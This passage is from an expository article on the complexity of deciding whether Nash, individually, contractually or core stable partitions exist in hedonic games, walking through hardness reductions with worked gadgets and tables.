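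| neg | ¬x₁, ¬x₂ |
| garbage | x₂, ¬x₂ |
| x₁ | her clause, pos, main |
| x₂ | her clause, pos, garbage |
| ¬x₁ | her clause, neg, main |
| ¬x₂ | her clause, neg, garbage |
| clause agent | her three literals, in any order |

The stalker likes the main agent, who regards her as an enemy, so they repeat the two-agent pursuit. All other friendships are mutual.

In any Nash stable partition of this game, coalitions have at most two members. In a larger coalition, a member with at most one friend there also has an enemy there and would rather be alone. Every member must therefore have at least two friends in the coalition, which means that some of the friendships form a closed loop. The shortest loop in the construction has eight agents, so a member with only two friends has at least five enemies and would leave. So every member needs at least three friends in the coalition, and only literal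 and clause agents have that many. A literal agent would need pos or neg as one of its three friends, but each of those has only two friends. That leaves only clause agents, who are not friends with one another and therefore cannot form such a coalition.

It remains to read a solution to the formula from the partition.

1. The main agent is not alone, because the stalker would join her. She is therefore with x₁ or ¬x₁. We call x true if she is with ¬x₁, and false if she is with x₁.
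2. No clause agent is alone, because each of her literals likes her best and would join her. Every clause agent is therefore with one of her literals.
3. That literal is true. Suppose instead that x is false, so the main agent is with x₁, and that a clause agent is with x₂. Both friends of pos are then with someone else, so pos is alone. But x₁ prefers pos to the main agent and would join her, which contradicts stability. The argument for a false negated literal is the same.

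Every clause therefore contains a true literal, so the formula has a solution.

Conversely, a solution gives a stable partition. Each clause agent forms a pair with the first true literal in her clause. If x is true, ¬x₁ joins the main agent and ¬x₂ joins neg. If x₁ is not with a clause agent, she joins pos. If x₂ is not with a clause agent, she joins pos when pos is free and garbage otherwise. If x is false, the roles are reversed. The stalker stays alone.

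Nobody wants to join an existing pair, because no three agents are all friends, so at least one of the pair would be her enemy. In particular, the stalker does not want to join the main agent, who is paired with x₁ or ¬x₁. Nobody wants to join an agent who is alone either. Nobody likes the stalker, and pos, neg and garbage are alone only if each of their friends is with someone she prefers.

This construction is not enough for individual stability, because the main agent could veto the stalker's arrival. Peters and Elkind therefore make the stalker the main agent's best friend and add a ring of nine agents for every variable. Each agent in the ring prefers the next one to the previous one, as at the round table, and the ring has no individually stable partition on its own. It can be stabilised only if the stalker pairs with its first agent, which leaves eight agents who can form four pairs.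 The stalker still prefers the main agent, so if she were alone, the stalker would join her and she would welcome it. The main agent must therefore be with x₁ or ¬x₁ as before, and the rest of the proof needs little change.

A formula with 30 variables has 40 clauses and produces a game with 310 agents for Nash stability, or 580 for individual stability. Both agent counts grow in proportion to the formula's size, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

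In the version for Nash stability, we can divide the agents into two sides so that all friendships run between the sides. The result therefore also covers the stable marriage problem, in which people on two sides form pairs and may find some partners unacceptable. In that problem, deciding whether a Nash stable matching exists is NP-complete, although finding an individually stable one takes polynomial time. The version with rings cannot apply to marriages, because we cannot divide a ring of nine agents this way.

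### Which games the theorem covers

With the theorem, proving hardness for a new class only requires checking the conditions on pairs and enemies. Peters and Elkind do this for many classes, including the following.

| Class | How an agent judges a coalition |
|---|---|
| Individually rational coalition lists | by its place on a list of the coalitions she likes at least as much as being alone |
| Hedonic coalition nets | by weighted logical rules about who is in it |
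| Stable roommates | by her partner, with larger coalitions unacceptable |
| W-preferences | by its worst member |
| WB-preferences | by its worst member, with ties broken by its best |
| Additively separable games | by the sum of her values |
| Fractional hedonic games | by that sum divided by the coalition's size |
| Nash product games | by the product of her values |
| Midrange games | by the average of her highest and lowest value |
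| r-approval games, r at least 3 | by the sum of her r highest values |

Several of these results had already been proved separately. Ballester showed in 2004 that the existence problems for Nash and individual stability are NP-complete for individually rational coalition lists. Peters and Elkind show that they remain NP-complete even if each list has at most three entries, all of them pairs. For additively separable games, Sung and Dimitrov proved hardness for both notions in 2010 using games in which an agent can have up to 11 friends, while the general theorem needs only three.

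Brandl, Brandt and Strobel proved the corresponding results for fractional hedonic games in 2015. Peters and Elkind showed that strict preferences over individual agents do not make the problem easier. They also proved that deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is hard when agents have strict preferences and judge a coalition by its worst member, which answered a question that Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga had left open.

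Two companion theorems show that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-hard. The first needs weaker toxicity conditions but allows agents to be indifferent between friends. The second works without such indifference and also covers the strict core, but it adds conditions on how agents rank coalitions of three. Neither shows that the problem is in NP, because checking whether any group can deviate from a given partition can itself be hard.

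The theorem's conditions are sufficient for hardness but not necessary. Agents who use only a few different values cannot rank pairs freely, so Peters and Elkind suggested that such games might be easier. Brandt and colleagues showed that in additively separable games, Nash stability remains NP-complete to decide with just one positive and one negative value, provided that the negative value is at least as large in absolute terms. Sung and Dimitrov's earlier proof used four positive values and one negative. But individual stability becomes easy to decide under the same restriction because an individually stable partition always exists, as Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) note in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*.

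### When those left behind can object

Contractual Nash stability gives a veto to the members of the coalition an agent leaves, but not to those of the coalition she joins. The two-agent pursuit is not a No-instance here, because once a has joined b, a can prevent b from leaving. Sung and Dimitrov found a No-instance with four agents in 2007, but the complexity of the existence problem in additively separable games remained open until Bullinger (2022) proved it NP-complete in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*.

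In the four-agent game, r₁, r₂ and r₃ each value r₄ at 1. Agent r₁ values r₂ at 0, r₂ values r₃ at 0 and r₃ values r₁ at 0. All other values are −4. Nobody values r₁, r₂ or r₃ positively, so each of them is free to leave any coalition. No two of them can stay together, because one of the two values the other at −4. If r₄ is alone, r₁ joins her. Then r₃ joins them, since she values r₁ at 0 and r₄ at 1, and r₁ leaves because she values r₃ at −4. By symmetry, whichever of the three is with r₄, another joins them and the first one leaves.

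An outside agent can end this cycle by joining r₄ if she values r₄ positively and the other three dislike her. She then vetoes r₄'s departure, and her presence keeps the others away. Bullinger uses such agents in a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Each element to be covered has its own copy of the four-agent game, and each permitted triple has three outside agents, one for each of its elements. Each outside agent can stabilise her element's copy.

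So far, nothing prevents the agents of every triple from helping, even if the triples overlap. Bullinger therefore adds extra copies of the four-agent game, one for each triple that an exact cover would leave unused. To stabilise an extra copy, all three agents of a triple must join its fourth agent together. Each of the three has a "shadow" who values her at 3 and the other two at −2 each. If all three are together, a shadow would get 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 by joining them, so it stays away. If one is missing, the shadow of either remaining agent gains by joining, which drives away the fourth agent and leaves the copy unstable.

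Suppose the elements are a to f and the triples are {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {d, e, f}. An exact cover uses two triples and leaves one, so there is one extra copy, and the game has 46 agents. The agents for {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} separate and stabilise the six element copies, while those for {b, c, d} stay together and stabilise the extra copy. In general, stabilising the extra copies takes so many triples that the remaining ones can cover every element only if they do not overlap.

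Bullinger also replaces the veto with a majority vote, either in the coalition an agent joins (majority-in stability) or in the one she leaves (majority-out stability). For both notions, Bullinger shows that some games have no stable partition and that deciding whether one exists is hard, even when agents only distinguish friends from enemies. But slightly stronger restrictions make stable partitions easy to find.

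If the agents' values change after a stable partition has formed, they may want a new stable partition close to the old one, because reorganising everyone may be disruptive. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (Frank, Novaković and Romen, 2026) shows that finding such a partition in additively separable games is NP-complete for Nash, individual and contractual Nash stability.

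### Limits on coalition size

Many real groups, such as student project groups, have a minimum or maximum size. Bullinger and colleagues study additively separable games in which every coalition must have at least λ and at most μ members. Some numbers of agents then have no valid partition; eight agents, for example, cannot form groups of five to seven. If λ is smaller than μ, however, a valid partition exists whenever there are enough agents.

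An agent may move only to a coalition that is within the limits after she joins. Checking all such moves still takes polynomial time, so the existence problems remain in NP. Bullinger and colleagues determine the complexity for all four standard notions when there is only an upper limit.

| Stability notion | Upper limit of 2 | Upper limit of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | NP-complete | NP-complete |
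| Individual stability | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Contractual Nash stability | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Contractual individual stability | polynomial time | polynomial time |

For contractual Nash stability with pairs, a simple algorithm always finds a stable partition. It goes through the agents in any order and lets each agent who is still free choose the free agent she values most, if that value is positive. An agent who chose her partner cannot do better with anyone who was still free. An agent who was chosen cannot leave, because her partner would object. Agents who end up alone do not value one another positively, because any who did would have chosen a partner on her turn. With coalitions of three, the four-agent gadget can again be used to prove hardness.

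When coalitions have a minimum size, the existence of a stable partition can depend on whether an agent may leave a coalition that would then be too small. Let the lower limit λ be 2 and the upper limit μ be 3, and let agent c and three others value each other at 1, while those three value one another at 0. The only valid partitions consist of two pairs. Either agent in the pair without c would gain by joining c's pair, and nobody would lose, but the move would leave her partner alone. If such moves are allowed, no valid partition is even contractually individually stable, whereas forbidding them makes every valid partition stable because nobody can move.

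If agents may leave a coalition even when this takes it below the lower size limit, deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete for every upper limit μ of at least 4 and every lower limit below it. The proof again uses a pursuit, in which one agent wants to join the others, who want to avoid her and are safe only in a full coalition. Bullinger and colleagues reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets and represent each permitted triple by μ − 3 agents, who need exactly three more to fill their coalition. These three can be the agents for the triple's elements or one of a limited number of spare groups of three. The agents can all be safe only if an exact cover exists. When the lower limit is 2 or more, an agent cannot escape by being alone, so the game also includes dummy agents whose coalitions have room for her.

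If the two limits differ, the complexity of Nash stability remains open only when the minimum is two and the maximum is three.

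## Why is the existence question for the core harder still?

Verifying core stability is coNP-complete in additively separable games, so deciding whether a core stable partition exists could be harder than any problem in NP. Woeginger (2013) proved in *A hardness result for core stability in additive hedonic games* that this existence problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### One question, two quantifiers

Written out in full, the existence problems for Nash stability and the core look alike.

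- Nash stability: is there a partition such that, for every agent and every move open to her, she does not gain by moving?
- Core: is there a partition such that, for every coalition S, at least one member of S does not gain by forming it?

In the first question, an algorithm can check everything after "such that" in polynomial time by trying every move. In the second, "for every" covers exponentially many coalitions, and the reduction from Clique shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the check for all additively separable games unless P equals NP.

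The existence question for the core is still in Σ₂ᵖ. With 50 agents, a partition and a coalition can each be written with only 50 entries, and testing whether the coalition blocks the partition takes at most 50 comparisons. The same argument works for the strict core.

Peters (2015), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, also describes the upper bound as a procedure. The procedure guesses a partition, then uses an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step, to check whether some coalition blocks the partition. If a polynomial-time algorithm can do this check instead, the existence problem is in NP, because the guess is the only nondeterministic step.

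The existence problem is in NP if every agent lists the coalitions she likes at least as much as being alone. Only listed coalitions can block an individually rational partition, so an algorithm can test them one by one. Ballester showed that the problem is NP-complete in this case. It is also in NP if only coalitions up to a fixed size may break away. Peters therefore thinks the root cause of the extra difficulty is that blocking coalitions can be very large.

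Verification can be hard without the existence problem being hard, as in enemy-oriented games. Verification is also hard for altruistic games, but Rothe and Schlotter report that nobody has classified the complexity of the existence problem for them.

Even a problem that has both quantifiers and no trivial answer can be easier than Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, studies whether some partition beats every other one in a majority vote. A game has at most one such partition, and Gilboa proves the problem complete for a class that is contained in Σ₂ᵖ and most likely smaller. The quantifiers therefore give only an upper bound on a problem's complexity, and the lower bound for the core needs a separate proof.

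### First lower bounds

Sung and Dimitrov gave the first hardness proof for the core in additively separable games, by reducing Exact Cover by 3-Sets to the existence question. Their game has a separate round table of five agents for each element to be covered. Each agent values her right-hand neighbour at 17, her left-hand neighbour at 18 and each other agent at the table at a large negative number. On its own, such a table has no core stable partition, for the same reason as the table with values 1 and 2.

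One agent at each table represents an element. If three elements form a permitted triple, their agents can leave their tables and form a coalition with an extra agent who represents the triple. Each of the three values the extra agent at 14 and the other two at 2, for a total of 18. None of them then has a reason to join her right-hand neighbour for 17, and the four agents left at each table can form two stable pairs. A table can be stable only if its agent leaves in this way, so a core stable partition exists if and only if some of the triples together cover every element exactly once.

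Sung and Dimitrov proved NP-hardness for the strict core as well. They wrote that they did not know whether either problem was in NP.

The pairs at these tables keep changing because an agent and her neighbour value each other differently. Symmetric values guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists, but the core can still be empty. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig showed this with a six-agent game adapted from Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez.

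Agents 1 to 6 sit in a circle, in order. Neighbours value each other alternately at 6 and 5, starting with 6 between agents 1 and 2. Agents 1, 3 and 5 value one another at 4. All remaining pairs value each other at −33.

No agent's positive values add up to more than 19, so anyone in a coalition with an agent she values at −33 would rather be alone. The only coalitions in which nobody would rather be alone are single agents, some pairs, {1, 3, 5} and three other triples. Each member of a pair gets at most 6, and each member of {1, 3, 5} gets 8. Each member of the other three triples gets more than 8, but the amounts differ within a triple.

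| Triple | Utility of each member |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | agent 1: 10, agent 2: 11, agent 3: 9 |
| {3, 4, 5} | agent 3: 10, agent 4: 11, agent 5: 9 |
| {5, 6, 1} | agent 5: 10, agent 6: 11, agent 1: 9 |

Suppose a partition contains {1, 2, 3}. Agent 3 gets 9 there and would get 10 in {3, 4, 5}. Agents 4 and 5 can get at most 6 outside {1, 2, 3}, so they would gain too, and {3, 4, 5} blocks the partition. Similarly, {5, 6, 1} blocks any individually rational partition that contains {3, 4, 5}, and {1, 2, 3} blocks any that contains {5, 6, 1}. If a partition contains none of these triples, nobody gets more than 8, so {1, 2, 3} blocks it by giving each of its members at least 9. The core is therefore empty.

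The reduction relies on what happens in this game when agent 6 leaves. The other five can then form {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, and no coalition among them blocks this partition. Aziz and colleagues give every element of the cover problem its own copy of the game and let the sixth agents of three copies join an agent who represents a permitted triple of elements. Each sixth agent values the triple's agent at 10¼ and the other two sixth agents at ½ each, so she gets 11¼, more than the 11 she could get in her own copy. If one of the three is missing, the other two get 10¾ and can be drawn back to their own copies. Deciding whether the core or the strict core is empty is therefore NP-hard even with symmetric values.

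Both proofs start from a problem in NP, whose question has a single "is there", so they show that the core is at least as hard as such problems but not that it is harder. Showing that it is harder requires a reduction from a problem with both quantifiers. Woeginger's 2013 proof uses such a reduction and closes the gap for the core, but not for the strict core. Woeginger's survey lists the strict core as an open problem that "should be doable", and Peters solved it with a construction that shows particularly clearly where the second quantifier goes.

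### Formulas with an opponent

Peters starts from formulas such as

∃x ∀y (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y),

which asks whether we can set x so that, for every setting of y, the part after the quantifiers is true. This part consists of terms joined by "or". A term contains two or three literals joined by "and". We can think of the question as a contest in which we set the x-variables and an opponent then sets the y-variables, trying to make every term false.

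The formula above is true. If we set x to true, the opponent can make either term false, but not both. The formula

∃x ∀y (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y)

is false. If we set x to true, the opponent sets y to false, and if we set x to false, she sets y to true. Either way, both terms are false.

With many variables, both tasks are hard because we and the opponent each have exponentially many settings to choose from. Stockmeyer proved in the 1970s that deciding whether such a formula is true is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This result depends on how the formula arranges "and" and "or". If the formula were a list of clauses that all had to be true, the opponent would only have to find one clause she could make false. A computer could check the clauses one at a time, so the question would be in NP.

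### Turning the contest into a game

Peters first builds a Boolean hedonic game, in which each agent approves some coalitions and disapproves of the others. She is indifferent between coalitions she approves, and between those she disapproves of. A logical formula about who is in the coalition determines whether she approves it. For example, an agent with the formula (j or k) and not l approves any coalition that contains j or k but not l.

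Hedonic games with yes/no preferences always have a core stable partition, but a strict core stable one may fail to exist. A partition is in the strict core if no coalition weakly blocks it, meaning that no coalition would make some member better off and none worse off. An agent who approves of her current coalition will therefore join only another one she approves of, while an agent who disapproves of hers will join any coalition, because none can make her worse off.

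For a formula with one x-variable, one y-variable and two terms, the game has nine agents. The agents x, x̄, y and ȳ stand for the literals x, ¬x, y and ¬y. Agents t and f help set x to true or false. Agents c₁ and c₂ each correspond to one term; Peters calls them clause agents because the negation of a term is a clause. The formula agent φ represents the opponent.

| Agent | Which coalitions she approves |
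|---|---|
| x | those with x̄ and f but without t |
| x̄ | those with x and t but without f |
| t, f | those without φ |
| y | those without ȳ |
| ȳ | those without y |
| c₁ | those without φ, and those with c₂ and a literal that makes the first term false |
| c₂ | those without φ, and those with a literal that makes the second term false |
| φ | those with c₁ and at least one of x and x̄ |

To set x to true, we form the coalition {t, x, x̄} and leave everyone else alone. To set x to false, we form {f, x, x̄} instead. In {t, x, x̄}, agent x̄ approves of the coalition and x does not. We make the true literal dissatisfied so that she is free to join a coalition with φ, while the false literal is content and stays.

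Take the true formula (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y) and the partition into {t, x, x̄} and six single agents. Only agents x and φ disapprove of their coalitions, so a weakly blocking coalition must satisfy one of them.

Agent x needs a coalition that includes x̄ and f but not t. But x̄ approves her present coalition and would disapprove of this one, so she refuses.

Agent φ needs c₁. Since c₁ is content now, she joins φ only if c₂ joins too and x̄ or ȳ makes the first term false. Agent c₂ needs x̄ or y to make the second term false. Agent x̄ will not join, because she would need t, who refuses any coalition with φ. The coalition would therefore need ȳ for the first term and y for the second, but these two refuse to be together. No coalition weakly blocks the partition, so it is in the strict core.

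The false formula is (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y), with the same partition. When x is true, the opponent sets y to false, and the matching coalition is {φ, c₁, c₂, x, ȳ}.

- φ is with c₁ and x, so she now approves her coalition and gains.
- c₁ is with c₂ and with ȳ, who makes the first term false.
- c₂ is with x, who makes the second term false.
- ȳ is not with y, so she is as content as before.
- x was dissatisfied and still is, so she loses nothing.

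One member gains and nobody loses, so this coalition weakly blocks the partition. If we set x to false instead, {φ, c₁, c₂, x̄, y} weakly blocks the resulting partition for the same reasons.

The nine agents have 21,147 possible partitions, and we have looked at only two. To prove that the game built from the false formula has no stable partition, Peters takes an arbitrary partition and shows that it is not stable.

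1. Exactly one of x and x̄ approves her coalition. They cannot both approve, since x wants f without t and x̄ wants t without f. If neither approved, {t, x, x̄} would weakly block the partition, because x̄ would gain and the other two would not lose.
2. Agent φ disapproves of hers. If she approved it, x or x̄ would be with her. Since one of these two is content, both are in the same coalition as t or f. That agent would then also be with φ, and would leave to be alone.
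3. We count the dissatisfied literal as true. Since the formula is false, the opponent has a reply that makes every term false. The coalition of φ, both clause agents and the literals that are true under this reply satisfies φ and makes nobody worse off, so it weakly blocks the partition.

The general construction works the same way. It has four agents for every x-variable, two for every y-variable, one clause agent for every term, and the formula agent φ. Each clause agent except the last requires the next one to be in its coalition, so φ needs all of them and the coalition must make every term false. For 20 x-variables, 20 y-variables and 100 terms, the game has 221 agents, and no agent's preferences mention more than five others. But we can set the x-variables in about a million ways, and for each of these the opponent can set the y-variables in about a million ways.

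In the earlier reduction from Clique, a blocking coalition represented a solution to an NP problem, while in the reductions for Nash stability a stable partition represented one. In the reduction for core existence, the partition represents our choice of x and a blocking coalition represents the opponent's choice of y. Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether some x works against every y.

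### From approval to numbers

In an additively separable game, an agent cannot directly demand "c₂ and one of these three literals", but Peters gets the same effect through the choice of values. The clause agents are arranged in a ring. Each assigns a value of 13 to each of her two neighbours and 5 to every literal that makes her term false. She also assigns 30 to a helper, who refuses to be in a coalition with any of the other agents the clause agent likes.

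A clause agent therefore gets 30 by staying with her helper. Her two neighbours alone would give her only 26, and one neighbour with three literals only 13 + 15 = 28, but both neighbours with at least one literal would give her at least 31. So she leaves her helper only if both neighbours leave theirs. The same is true of each neighbour, so the whole ring has to leave together, and for each term the coalition must include a literal that makes it false.

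Agents x and x̄ value each other at −10. Agent x values t at 14 and f at 20, while x̄ values t at 20 and f at 14. In {t, x, x̄}, agent x therefore gets 14 − 10 = 4 and x̄ gets 20 − 10 = 10. Since a literal gets 5 from a clause agent, the true literal x will leave to join one, but the false literal x̄ will not.

Peters also adds a variable w with its own clause, which is satisfied whether w is true or false. This guarantees that a coalition of the whole ring contains an x-literal or a literal of w, which Peters needs to show that the ring cannot already be together in a stable partition. The game for the false formula above then has 20 agents. If we set x and w to true, the blocking coalition consists of the three clause agents together with w, x and ȳ.

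| Agents | Utility in the partition | Utility in the blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| the three clause agents | 30 | 13 + 13 + 5 = 31 |
| w and x | 14 − 10 = 4 | 5 |
| ȳ | 0 | 5 |

All six members strictly gain, so the coalition blocks the partition for the core as well as the strict core. Peters shows that if the formula is true, the game has a partition in the strict core, and any such partition is also in the core. If the formula is false, even the core is empty. The same construction therefore proves that the existence problems for the core and the strict core are both Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

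The values in this game are symmetric. If the formula comes from a restricted version of the problem in which each variable appears only two or three times, each agent also has a non-zero value for at most ten others, however large the game is. Earlier reductions needed large negative values between most pairs of agents. The core question therefore remains just as hard when agents care about only a few others, or when they always agree on how much they like each other. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024) shows that the question stays Σ₂ᵖ-complete even on graphs with a bounded vertex cover number, where every non-zero relationship involves at least one of a fixed number of agents.

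### Friends, enemies and neutral agents

Peters's game uses values between −100 and 30, but three different values are enough. In *Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies*, Ota, Barrot and colleagues (2017) start from enemy-oriented games, where a friend has value 1 and an enemy has value −n, and add neutral agents with value 0.

Without neutral agents, these games always have a core stable partition. In a coalition without enemies, everyone is friends with everyone else, so all members have the same utility and agree that larger coalitions of this kind are better. With neutral agents, this agreement no longer holds, because two members of the same coalition can have different numbers of friends in it.

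Ota and colleagues use this to rebuild the round table with groups in place of single agents. Fifteen agents form five groups of three, arranged in a circle. An agent's friends are the two others in her group, all three agents in the next group and two of the three in the previous group. She is neutral toward the third agent in the previous group, and the agents in the remaining two groups are her enemies.

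If two neighbouring groups form a coalition, each member of the first group has 2 + 3 = 5 friends in it and each member of the second has 2 + 2 = 4. In a group on its own, each member has only two. Every group therefore prefers joining the next group to joining the previous one, and prefers either to being alone. Ota and colleagues show that no group can be split in a core stable partition, so at best the groups form two pairs and leave one group over. The group before the leftover one is then paired with its own predecessor. If it joined the leftover group instead, its members would go from four friends to five and the leftover group's members from two to four, so these two groups block the partition.

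With neutral agents, the existence problems for the core and the strict core are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The result for the strict core also holds if agents put friends first, with values n, 0 and −1, although a core stable partition then always exists. These games are not symmetric. In a talk on the earlier paper, Peters (2017) listed the core and the strict core with symmetric values for friends, neutral agents and enemies as open. For symmetric games in which friends and enemies count equally, with values 1, 0 and −1, even NP-hardness was open.

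### Choosing cells to avoid a clique

Ota and colleagues start from a version of Clique with two quantifiers, rather than from formulas. The vertices of a graph are divided among cells, which are arranged in rows of two. We choose one cell from every row, and the opponent then looks for a clique of k vertices in the chosen cells. The problem asks whether we can choose the cells so that no such clique exists.

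Suppose the first row has cells {a} and {b}, the second row has cells {c} and {d}, the edges are ac, ad and bc, and k = 2. The answer is yes because we can choose {b} and {d}, which have no edge between them and therefore contain no clique of two. If we add the edge bd, every choice contains a clique of two, so the answer is no. In general, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Aziz, Brandl and colleagues use the same problem to prove that the core question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in fractional hedonic games, even if all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1. The hardness comes from dividing each agent's total value by the size of her coalition. Without that division, the game is additively separable, and the question is trivial because the grand coalition gives every agent the most she can get.

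The proof again needs a No-instance, here a fractional game with these values and an empty core, and for some time nobody knew whether one existed. Aziz and colleagues found an example with 40 agents in 15 cliques of two or three, and they do not know whether a smaller one exists. As with the six-agent game, removing one particular agent makes it stable, so the other 39 have a core stable partition.

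In the reduction, each row has an agent who belongs to such a game of 40 agents. That game is stable only if she joins a coalition outside it, and the construction lets her join the vertices of either cell in her row. She joins those of the cell we did not choose. These vertices do better with her than in any coalition of vertices, so the opponent cannot use them.

Each vertex in a chosen cell is grouped with its own companion agents in a clique of k − 1 agents, much as in Woeginger's reduction from Clique. This gives the vertex a utility of (k − 2)/(k − 1), which would rise to (k − 1)/k in a clique of k vertices. If the chosen cells contain such a clique, it blocks the partition.

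Because utilities are divided by coalition size, a large coalition can be attractive even if it is not a clique. This complication does not arise in additively separable games with toxic enemies. In a coalition of ten where each agent is friends with all but one of the others, each gets 8/10, which is more than the 3/4 she gets in a clique of four. The opponent might then succeed without finding a clique of five. Aziz and colleagues avoid this by using a version of the problem in which k is more than half the number of vertices in the chosen cells. A vertex that joined a coalition containing even one non-friend would then get less than it has now, so only a clique of at least k vertices can block.

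## When does the gap shrink, disappear or reverse?

Core existence is harder than Nash existence in additively separable games because blocking coalitions are hard to find and the core can be empty. If blocking coalitions can be found quickly, core existence is at most NP-complete, like Nash existence. If the core is never empty, the answer to the existence question is always yes, although finding or checking a stable partition may still be hard. In both cases, Nash existence can be the harder problem.

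### Lists of acceptable coalitions

If each agent gives a ranked list of only the coalitions she likes at least as much as being alone, an algorithm can find any blocking coalition by going through the lists. Ballester proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete in this setting. Woeginger gives a short proof of hardness by reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets.

The proof uses a No-instance with only three agents, a, b and c, who accept pairs but not the coalition of all three. Agent a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. If all three are alone, any pair blocks. If a and b are together, {b, c} blocks, because b prefers c to a and c prefers b to being alone. The other two pairs are blocked in the same way.

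For every element x of the cover problem, the game has three agents x, x′ and x″ who form such a cycle. Agent x prefers x″ to x′, x′ prefers x to x″, and x″ prefers x′ to x. But x likes the permitted triples that contain her element even more, and she is indifferent between them.

In the earlier example, with permitted triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the game has 18 agents. The exact cover gives the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and six pairs {x′, x″}. Each element agent has one of her top choices, and each x″ is with her favourite. Each x′ would prefer x, but x will not leave her triple. The partition is therefore core stable. Conversely, if x is not in a permitted triple, she and her two companions are in the unstable cycle. Every element agent in a core stable partition must therefore be in a permitted triple, and since coalitions do not overlap, these triples form an exact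 cover.

No list in this example has more than five entries. According to Peters and Elkind, Deineko and Woeginger showed that core existence is NP-complete even if each list has only two entries, each a coalition of three agents. Nash existence is also NP-complete for short lists, so the two existence problems are equally hard in this format.

The list format suits agents who accept few coalitions. In an additively separable game, an agent who values all 49 other agents positively would have to list all 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) coalitions she could belong to.

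If agents list all coalitions, including those they find unacceptable, the input is so long that trying every partition takes only slightly more than polynomial time, roughly L to the power log log L, where L is the input length. The exponent is about 6 for 64 agents and about 10 for 1,024. Core existence is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete in this format, because if it were, every problem in NP could be solved almost as fast. Woeginger left the exact complexity open in 2012 and suggested the little-known class LOGLOGNP as a starting point. No later paper seems to have settled the question.

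### Preferences over coalition size

In an anonymous game, an agent cares only about the size of her coalition. Woeginger's example is a chess club whose members want groups of even size so that everyone can play.

An algorithm can search for a blocking coalition by counting, for each size s from 1 to n, the agents who prefer s to the size of their present coalition. If there are at least s such agents, any s of them form a blocking coalition. For example, if ten agents are in two groups of five and four of them would rather be in a group of four, those four block the partition. The search takes at most n² comparisons, about as many as checking Nash stability.

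Core existence is therefore in NP, and Ballester proved that it is NP-complete for anonymous games too. A related proof by Darmann and colleagues, which Woeginger presents, shows how sizes alone can encode an exact cover. Each agent approves only some coalition sizes, and the question is whether the agents can be divided into coalitions so that everyone is in one of a size she approves. The third permitted triple, for example, has nine agents of its own, who approve sizes 9 and 12. Each element has one agent, who approves size 12 if the third triple contains her element. Only these twelve agents approve size 12, so a coalition of 12 that satisfies its members must include all of them. If the triple is not part of the cover, its nine agents form a coalition of 9. The other triples use different sizes, chosen so that no two triples share one. Everyone can be satisfied exactly when there is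 an exact cover.

Core stability is easier to achieve than satisfying everyone. If agents only approve or disapprove of coalition sizes, an algorithm can look for a size s that at least s unassigned agents approve, put s of them together and repeat. When it finds no more such sizes, it puts each remaining agent in a coalition of its own. The remaining agents cannot form a coalition whose size they all approve, and the other agents cannot gain by moving because they already have a size they approve, so the partition is core stable.

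Nash stability is harder in these games. *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (2019) cites a proof by Peters that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-hard even if each agent approves of at most four coalition sizes. A single dissatisfied agent can upset a partition by joining a coalition that is one member short of a size she likes, even if her arrival makes the coalition worse for everyone already in it. By contrast, a blocking coalition needs enough dissatisfied agents who all want the same size.

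The same paper shows that the Nash question can be answered in polynomial time if each agent approves only one size. If no agent approves size 1, for example, the grand coalition is Nash stable, because an agent can leave it only to be alone.

### Preferences set by one member

Blocking coalitions are also easy to find if agents judge a coalition by its best member and break ties in favor of the smaller coalition. An agent then needs only one attractive partner to gain from joining a new coalition. Woeginger describes an algorithm by Cechlárová and Hajduková that uses this fact.

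For each k from 1 to n, the algorithm looks for a blocking coalition of at most k agents. It draws an arrow from i to j if i would gain from every coalition of at most k agents that includes j. This is the case if i likes j more than the best member of her present coalition, or if she likes them equally and her present coalition has more than k members. If the arrows contain a cycle of at most k agents, these agents form a blocking coalition, since each of them is with the agent her arrow points to. Conversely, in a blocking coalition of k agents, every member has an arrow to another member or to herself, so following these arrows leads to a cycle within the coalition. Finding the shortest cycle takes polynomial time.

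If no agent is indifferent between two others, a similar method always produces a core stable partition. Each agent points at her favourite, and the agents on a cycle form a coalition. The remaining agents then point at their favourites among themselves, and the process repeats. For example, suppose a points at b, b at c, c at a, d at a, and e at d. The first coalition is {a, b, c}. If d and e like each other, they form the second. Agent d would still prefer to be with a, but a is already with her favourite, b, and could gain only from a smaller coalition that includes b. Agent b would join only if c did too, and a coalition containing all three is no smaller than {a, b, c}.

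With ties, deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-complete. An individually stable partition always exists, and Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga show how to find one in linear time. Their algorithm starts with the grand coalition and removes any agent who likes nobody still in it, until no such agent remains. Each removed agent stays alone. She does not like anyone who was still in the coalition when she was removed, so she vetoes any of them joining her. Aziz and colleagues left open the complexity of deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists with ties.

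If agents judge a coalition by its worst member, an algorithm can find out whether any coalition blocks a partition by checking only single agents and pairs. Suppose a coalition S with three or more members blocks the partition. Each member then likes everyone else in S more than the worst member of her present coalition, so any two members of S would also gain by forming a pair. With 50 agents, the algorithm has to check at most 50 single agents and 1,225 pairs.

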